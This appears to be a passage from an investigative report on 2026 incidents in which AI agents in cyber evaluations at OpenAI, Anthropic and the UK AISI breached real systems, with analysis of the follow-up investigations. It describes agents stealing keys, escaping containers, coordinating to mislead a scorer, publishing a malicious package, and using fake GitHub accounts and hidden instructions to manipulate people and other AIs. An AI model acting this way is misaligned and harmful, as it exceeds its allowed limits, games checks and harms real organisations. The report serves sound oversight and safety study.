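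OpenAI can't attribute the incident to an unusual prototype alone, because Sol, a commercial product, played a smaller but significant part. One Sol agent repeated a method discovered by another agent and ran code on a Hugging Face production worker. It obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Another Sol agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. A third used a credential it had found on the message board to read ten protected rows from a dataset. These agents ran without cyber classifiers and followed a route that the research model had opened.

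Outsiders cannot check how the research model would behave in other conditions, because OpenAI encrypted it and restricted access to it after the incident. The METR team was never able to run it.

### Inside OpenAI's own systems

While some agents attacked Hugging Face, others attacked OpenAI. OpenAI says its own losses were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise, but both sets of events involved the same package store, message board and account at Organization 1.

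On July 9, an agent tried to replace the program it had been told to attack with a version it controlled. It exploited another unknown flaw to put its version in the package store under the trusted program's name. If OpenAI's test system had loaded this version, the agent could have completed its task easily. OpenAI found no sign that any run loaded it.

On July 13, agents used another previously unknown flaw to run code inside the store and steal the key used to sign administrator logins. With the key, they could create valid administrator logins at will. A week after OpenAI had repaired the store, agents were in full control of it again. OpenAI's report describes no alert at this point.

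On July 19, agents in a separate test run found material that the earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone on the research network could read. It included the stolen key in encrypted form and what they needed to decrypt it, and the key again gave agents administrator access. These agents ran on a third model, which was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. It was also an unreleased research model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training.

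On the same day, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of a container and take control of the machine it ran on. They then gained administrator control of a whole cluster at OpenAI. They read 956 secrets (stored passwords, keys and similar credentials), some of which belonged to OpenAI's security tools. They also set up connections that may have exposed a few internal systems to the internet.

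OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, after unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the secrets, took over the machine and created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent captured its flag as the test intended, by exploiting a memory flaw in the target program.

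Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws in the package store. The agents may not have used all eight in the incident, because OpenAI's models also found flaws during the review that followed.

### How the two companies discovered the connection

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. It had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but not who was running it or which model it used. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an openly available model with none.

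OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of its data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the announcement with the company's own tests, even though Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents that seemed to be built on security research software.

During the July 19 investigation, responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files from the Organization 1 account. On July 20, they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies had been investigating the same event, and OpenAI said so publicly on July 21.

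OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. The two companies connected it to OpenAI's agents on July 20, twelve days after the agents regained internet access and a week after Hugging Face shut them out. OpenAI made the discovery through a later break-in on its own systems and a conversation with Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of what models write in their reasoning. It believes the current system, if it had been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. However, an alert only helps if the people who receive it stop the run, and on June 27 they did not. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

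### Why the accounts begin on different dates

Readers who compare the published accounts will find at least five starting dates. Each marks a different event:

| Date | Where it comes from | What began |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | OpenAI, list of events | Agents first wrote a file to the package store |
| May 8 | OpenAI, main account | An agent with an impossible task tried to exploit the store |
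| June 26 | Wijk and colleagues | Agents became administrators of the store |
| July 8 | OpenAI, main account | Agents regained internet access after the repair |
| July 9 | Hugging Face | The first action in the records that Hugging Face recovered |

Hugging Face based its date on the records it had. According to the summary of the July 27 timeline that the security expert Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, its staff retrieved logs from the agents' base at Modal while fighting off the intrusion, and the first entry is from 02:28 UTC on July 9. Hugging Face could not see what the agents had done earlier inside OpenAI. Fortune gives July 9 as the day the attack began, but on that day the agents were taking over the base, not Hugging Face.

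Hugging Face also says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, in a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This fits OpenAI's times, since there were about 58 hours between the first leak of internal files on July 11 and the last recorded action on July 13.

The first entry in Hugging Face's logs is six hours earlier than the time when OpenAI says agents first ran code at the Modal base. The logs also include answers that agents submitted to the CyberGym application there, so the earliest entries may be unsuccessful attempts.

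The case looks like a fast attack that took OpenAI by surprise if the account starts on July 8, but an account that starts in May shows a slow build-up that OpenAI staff noticed at least twice before the outage. OpenAI chose June 26 as the starting point for the METR investigation, on the grounds that agents first gained administrator access that day. As a result, the only independent investigators with access to the agents' full transcripts did not examine the weeks of training in which the agents first learned to use the package store this way.

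## What did the agents achieve by working together?

OpenAI had meant to keep its ExploitGym agents apart. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The 700 figure comes from an AI classifier that also counted preparation, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so not all 700 broke into something.

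Most agents never joined, and those that looked for a way around the test usually had an impossible task. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved.

### From a request for help to a shared project

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program discards whatever the assigned flaw produces. It had noticed other agents using the same package store, and late on July 8 it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. Agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular.

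Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. One agent suggested how ExploitGym generates its flags, and another confirmed the idea by capturing its own flag and checking that it matched. Any agent could then have passed by submitting the right flag. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its judge to fail them for not using the assigned flaw. They spent the next few days trying to mislead this judge, which OpenAI had not included in its version of the test.

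METR and Redwood said the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, according to a statement in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Earlier coverage had described the attack as a search for the answer key, and *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrected Platformer's reporting on this point. The two motives overlapped, though. The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

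About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of research notes and let it take over. The new agent called itself PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted part of the name). It split the work into several projects and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and many recipients passed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

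This agent had a lot of influence, but it was not in command. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the busiest hour gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. The rest seem to have read the board and chosen their own tasks.

During the attack, agents built on each other's work. They began searching for Hugging Face credentials when PHASEONE10841 asked the board for help getting a restricted dataset. One agent found the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers, another posted a working exploit, and hundreds dropped other projects to use it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

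The reason agents with separate tasks cooperated so readily is less certain. OpenAI trains its leading models to hand work to other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to situations without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Training also rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the outside investigators had no mandate to test it.

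### Rules, and what happened when agents ignored them

Hundreds of agents sharing the same tools soon got in one another's way, so they made rules. An agent could become the owner of a shared file or a piece of work. It could post a STOP, or a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone. Before doing something risky, it could announce the plan and give others a chance to post a VETO.

Working together sometimes went well. One team had agreed that only a shared file's owner would write to it. When the file disappeared and the owner stopped answering, a second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The file's owner thanked it after returning. In another case, a veto stopped an agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset.

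But nothing enforced the rules. One agent put a high-stakes proposal to the board and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Nobody answered in time, and the agent went ahead. Other agents ignored holds. An agent that had posted a hold complained that somebody had changed its work anyway, so the wrong thing was about to run.

Any agent could post under any name, which also caused trouble. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. An agent published one key and signed its messages with a matching secret key, so others could check that the same agent had written them all. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and together sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show only that a message came from whoever had first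 claimed the name, and at least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking it.

Useful ideas could take a while to spread. An agent created the first known personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it.

Mistakes also spread through the board. The agents' containers occasionally crashed and restarted, and agents pooled their observations to work out why. They first blamed a lack of memory, then dropped that theory when others reported counterexamples. Later, one agent wrongly predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, based on the gap between the previous two, and persuaded others to hurry their plans.

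### Agents that risked their own task

The agents could answer some questions only by running an experiment that would likely make the agent running it fail its own task. For example, an agent might disable its own target program to see whether the test system would restore it. If the system did not, the agent had almost no chance of passing. PHASEONE[big] appointed long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer for these experiments.

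Recruiters sometimes pressured other agents. One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that its score was already lost, that the result would save "hundreds", and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Another agent agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left.

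Volunteers did lose their runs. On July 9, one agent, encouraged by another, tried to force a restart and never posted again. Within minutes, other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat the experiment. Agents could also refuse. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, but called it off minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

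Wijk and colleagues describe much of this as altruism towards peers. They quote agents that used the word, and they did not notice any free-riding. However, many of the agents that volunteered thought they had little to lose. They had already seen their flag by a forbidden route, which they called being "poisoned", and expected the judge to fail them for it. There was no judge, so some of the apparent self-sacrifice came from a miscalculation. But agents also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, which this doesn't explain.

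### Could a single agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their best argument is that a group can run riskier experiments. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so a lone agent can never observe what the scorer does next. On the board, one agent could submit while others collected the evidence, and at least one such experiment revealed something about how the scorer starts. The group could also try experiments that might end an agent's run, because it could lose several members and continue the work.

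The board also preserved work. PHASEONE10841's notes were useful to its successor because they were stored outside either agent's run. More agents with no way to communicate would have made more attempts, but each would have had to start from the beginning.

The investigators attach serious caveats to the claim. They did not compare these agents with isolated ones, and could not have done so with the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. They say it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped rather than distracted. By July 13, the agents had still not found the general cheat they were seeking to get past the judge they imagined. One of their largest projects, an attempt to swap the target programs for easier ones, may have rested on a misunderstanding of how the test system worked. Most of the agents stopped suddenly on July 12, so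 nobody knows whether they would have got further.

An agent working alone might have broken into Hugging Face's servers, because one agent found both the working credentials and the first flaw. The investigators do not include the break-in in their list of milestones beyond a single agent. The later stages of the attack depended much more on the group, because different agents handled different steps. There is good evidence that cooperation made the attack larger and faster, but weaker evidence that it made the attack possible.

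OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated "agent collective" attacking others without authorisation, and says that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". The agents did get into Hugging Face, but they did so to pass their tasks, and the break-in did not give them what they needed. PHASEONE[big] seems to have lost interest in the attack once other agents found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test.

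According to Platformer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans. The speed is clear, since more than 50 agents with no previous contact formed a working group in three hours. But the incident doesn't show that agents coordinate better than humans. Human security teams also announce risky changes in advance, and they usually leave more time for objections than the 40 seconds the agents allowed.

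### How the investigation worked

OpenAI planned one two-day visit but later invited the three investigators back twice, for six days in total. The extra visits changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered only around 30% of the relevant activity, and they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the main board, then gave the investigators those agents' transcripts.

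To test the combined set of about 1,300, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They found a likely author for 99 and concluded that the set held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13, so missing data is a fairly small problem for that week.

Reading the data was harder. The investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do it. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing free, and METR took no payment. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that a proposed code change with a misleading description was malicious. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis,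 half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". He mainly concluded that nobody has a good way to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It let Wijk and colleagues quote 30 of the more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and they had to paraphrase or omit the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their claims.

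Critics objected that a company under investigation should not have this much control over a report described as independent, especially when future access depends on its goodwill. Others thought three people and six days were far too little. Critics also objected to the scope, which left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI cluster after July 13. Platformer points out that the public knows very little about what the agents did with their access to the cluster. Forlini adds that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, though Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told them to use only the assigned flaw.

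The complaints about scope are the most damaging, because even the most careful study of the July transcripts could not answer questions that OpenAI had excluded. Within that scope, the account of the break-in has independent support from Hugging Face's logs and from the links that Swarm traces recovered, so it is easier to trust than the account of how the agents organised themselves, for which there is much less outside evidence.

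## What happened in the tests run by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute?

OpenAI's July 21 announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests for similar problems. Anthropic started on July 23, found runs in which Claude seemed to have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, which it made public on July 30. AISI disclosed a case of its own on August 4.

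These cases were technically simpler than OpenAI's. We can learn more from them about how agents react to signs that a target is real, because Anthropic and AISI went back to the critical moments, or rebuilt them, to see what would have changed the agents' behaviour.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In six of them, Claude entered the systems of three real organisations, with four of the runs hitting the same company. All six took place in Irregular's misconfigured test environments, after the prompts had told Claude that it was offline and in a simulation. Claude got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and services that required no login.

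Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found more tests with internet access, including one with a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with traces of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. AI agents did much of the searching both times, so it is safer to treat four as a minimum.

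Nobody noticed the break-ins while they were happening. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident disclosed in July had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months.

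### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a certain user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions attacking the simulated application without finding the name. It then looked for anything else the company owned and found a real company with almost the same name, whose application was on the public internet.

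Opus 4.7 began attacking the real application almost at once. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user account. It lost access about 150 actions after finding the site.

The model counted 433 users, described them as real users of the application, and then considered which of them might be the flag. In all four runs, it identified the company's system as real at some point, but it never stopped for that reason.

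Anthropic later paused the recorded run at various points and questioned the model. Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also answered 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It usually guessed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers, since the exercise network could reach the site. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model answered every time that nobody had.

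Opus 4.7 was wrong about whether it had permission, and further evidence that the company was real made little difference. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript and letting the model continue from there. In unedited replays, the model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years lowered this only to 67%. Adding a notice forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator stopped the model completely.

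That is fairly encouraging, but most websites don't display a notice telling stray agents to leave. Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission to be there in only 1.5% of replays.

### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its simulated network with instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a particular Python package. The package didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic doesn't know whether the designers of the exercise intended this solution, but thinks it plausible. The plan would have hurt nobody in a sealed environment, but by about its 30th action, Mythos 5 had reached the real internet with credentials it found in the exercise.

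Mythos 5 spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and to register one it needed a phone number. It failed to find a free number, so it tried to get money for one, first with credentials for online payment services and then by looking for cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI accepted and published the package roughly 1,400 actions into the run.

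Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. The model was preparing another when its session timed out.

Mythos 5 had noticed the danger much earlier. At action 81, it remarked that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it convinced itself that the environment was staged. According to Anthropic's July account, the model didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, although the certificates were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof.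 A model's training data ends some time before people start using it, so the correct date can look wrong to it.

The model never properly reconsidered. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the output probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but rarely did while pursuing a plan that was acceptable only in a simulation.

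When questioned, Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that it might be affecting real systems as the run went on. It did so in about 88% of its answers shortly after committing to the plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to 0% when it published the package. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

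Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was real, or at least considered it, rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. In one replay it wrote that the package index looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

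Weakening the mistaken belief did not reduce the attacks, which suggests the belief was not their only cause. The model does not seem to have been wholly indifferent to real victims either, because the flat statement stopped it. Mythos 5 seems to have treated any uncertainty about whether the victims were real as permission to carry on. One weakness of the replays is that each started partway through the run, with the model's earlier conduct still in its context.

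Anthropic also looked beyond what the model wrote, using tools that translate its internal activity into text. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tools' output contained some sign that the environment was real. But these tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders to classify what the model wrote, and small changes in the wording of a question altered the answers. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

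An Anthropic monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour would probably have missed this run, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Anthropic has released the transcript of the run so that other researchers can examine it. In July it withheld the transcripts of the other runs to protect the organisations affected.

### The research model that tested the internet

The model in the third incident was an internal research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. It was still working on its assigned target when the test environment shut the target machine down, as it did automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for the missing machine and ended up on the internet.

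Unlike Mythos 5, this model tried hard to find out where it was. According to Anthropic, it used about 50,000 tokens running tests and considering the results, which were mixed. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

This model was also biased, though less than Mythos 5. During the run, it judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while another copy of the model put the figure at 66% for the same evidence. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

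The model then scanned roughly 9,000 real machines in search of its target. It misidentified the machines near its old target as those of other competitors in the exercise, and so treated them as permitted targets. It broke into one company's application through well-known weaknesses, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, labelled the system out of scope and stopped.

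In July, Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped by itself. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but the company warned that it could not be confident based on only three incidents.

Later replays make the model's decision to stop look much more like luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The company's name mattered, because the model never backed off when Anthropic replaced it with an invented one. The model always backed off when Anthropic added a statement that the situation was real to its reasoning. A small chance of stopping at each step might still add up over a long run, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would eventually have stopped.

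The research model was at least more candid about its reasoning than Mythos 5. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, it at least partly admitted this in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and accepted that the environment was real. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own run just after it had committed to its plan.

### An agent that tried to give up

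The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally broke its own exercise by giving the target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's. It understood that it could no longer reach the target and used a command to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The agent tried to give up seven more times.

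In between, the agent looked for other ways to reach the target and found the same open route to the internet that the research model had found. It entered a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to access and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

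This model never described its surroundings as a simulation. It assumed that the machines it found were part of the exercise, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an outside party in only about 1% of its reasoning steps. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the other three, largely because the model kept trying to stop, but Anthropic has also studied this case less closely. The faulty command explains why the agent was still running but not why it broke in, since the agent could have used up its budget without attacking anyone.

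### AISI's test of July 25 to 28

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI thought models with alignment training did not need specific instructions against deceiving people or using their internet access against outsiders, so it gave none.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

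That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by putting it inside what looked like an ordinary bug fix and submitting the fix for the project's owner to accept. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises AISI's technical report, explains that a series of coincidences led Mythos 5 to conclude that two unrelated developers and their projects were part of the exercise.

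The agent then researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. It used one fake account to endorse another and posted comments pressing a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

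According to AISI, the agent also sent people messages and files meant to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It hid instructions in places where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had never before seen a model target real people with this kind of manipulation.

In a small parallel to the message board at OpenAI, one agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts.

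Chaos Labs reports that earlier versions of the malicious code could have compromised developers or users who ran them. The final version depended on an address inside AISI's range and would not have worked anywhere else. This change fits an agent that was trying to solve its exercise and wrongly treated strangers as part of it. Those strangers would still have been at risk if they had accepted an earlier version.

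AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the activity had begun on July 25. AISI had general security monitoring but did not monitor the agents' behaviour in real time.

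AISI had made another mistake, an error in the prompt that led the agent in some runs to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. This probably made the behavior worse, but it doesn't fully explain it, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### What the agents believed about the people they targeted

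AISI wrote in its technical report that the agents acted against "what were, in practice, real people and organisations" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This wording leaves open whether the agents thought those people were real. In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

On October 23, AISI (2026) and Anthropic each published an investigation of this question. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and asked the model what was in scope. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problems were most pronounced in Mythos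 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

The attacks that Mythos 5 itself described as harmful to real people are hard to explain as honest mistakes. However, the rebuilt test was a simulation, and the model might have suspected this and given the answer that the question seemed to call for. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

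Anthropic's simulation of the incidents supports that advice. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. A model that habitually assumes it is in a simulation will be right in nearly every test, so testers may not find out that the habit is dangerous until the model reaches a real system.

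This also makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but the two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. If awareness is the main reason, the improvement may not carry over to real systems.

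Newer models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of OpenAI's Astra. Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra's cyber classifiers were off during the test, and every action was simulated.

Testers run Mythos 5 without safety classifiers, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic also supplies it in this form to invited organisations for defensive security work, unlike its general-release counterpart, Fable 5.

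### Outside reviews and new rules for testing

Anthropic and AISI both said they would have METR review their cases. By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement that gives METR broad access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. These terms apply for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. AISI was still settling the scope of its review in August. METR had published neither review by early December.

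In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. The assessment used only that report, without the access promised for the incident review, so it does not replace the incident review. Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July. For now, the most detailed public accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests, although AISI's findings are a partial check on Anthropic's because AISI studied Anthropic's model independently.

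Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and later resumed them under new rules, which it sets out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that every task has a solution. Prompts must state what is in scope, using instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". The change of wording is sensible because the instruction still applies if an agent finds a working connection and learns that the claim is false.

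AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time of iTnews' report. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that the institute could resume most of its evaluations, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of the agents.

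## Do agents cross boundaries during ordinary, non-security work?

Agents sometimes get around security controls when nobody has asked them to attack anything. OpenAI's agents first probed the company's package store in May while working on ordinary training tasks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar behaviour from agents used by their own staff. This behaviour seems to be rare, but nearly all the public figures on its frequency come from Anthropic.

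Many of the best-known accidents in everyday use are careless mistakes an agent makes with access it was given, such as deleting the wrong database with its own login. Using a password nobody gave it would be going around a control. Careless mistakes can do just as much damage, but giving the agent fewer permissions will usually prevent them. An agent that works around limits may respond to the same restriction by looking for more permissions.

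### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. This online catalogue accompanies the Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

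At most 26 of the 44 cases come from ordinary work, because the other 18 come from METR's own capability tests of the companies' models. METR chose those 18 from more than 100 cheating solutions, picking the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 cases came from public documents that METR had an AI agent search, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these 24 happened during real use. Companies shared the last two cases anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

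The cases include agents escaping sandboxes, giving themselves more permissions, inventing results and trying to hide what they had done. METR scored each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it went to deceive, and 25 involve some of both. Inventing a result is dishonest but doesn't cross a security boundary, so not all 44 cases are break-outs.

METR thinks the worst cases came close to what an agent would need for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without permission. But the agents METR has observed appear to be far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

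The catalogue doesn't give the number of tasks behind the 44 cases, so readers can't calculate from it how often agents break constraints on long tasks. The severity scores are also rough, because many of the public descriptions are very short and Claude Opus 4.7 did part of the scoring, including for seven incidents from its own system card.

### Agents working for Anthropic and OpenAI staff

Thirteen of METR's cases come from the system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them involved earlier versions of the model.

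Some of these versions clearly went around controls by searching low-level data about running programs for credentials. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including logins for messaging and source-control services. Occasionally the model tried this after a warning from the harness not to work around the obstacle. Anthropic describes no lasting damage from these cases.

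Other incidents look more like carelessness. A researcher asked the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results, and the model shut down every similar evaluation anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it put internal technical material on a public web page, although the user had not wanted it published.

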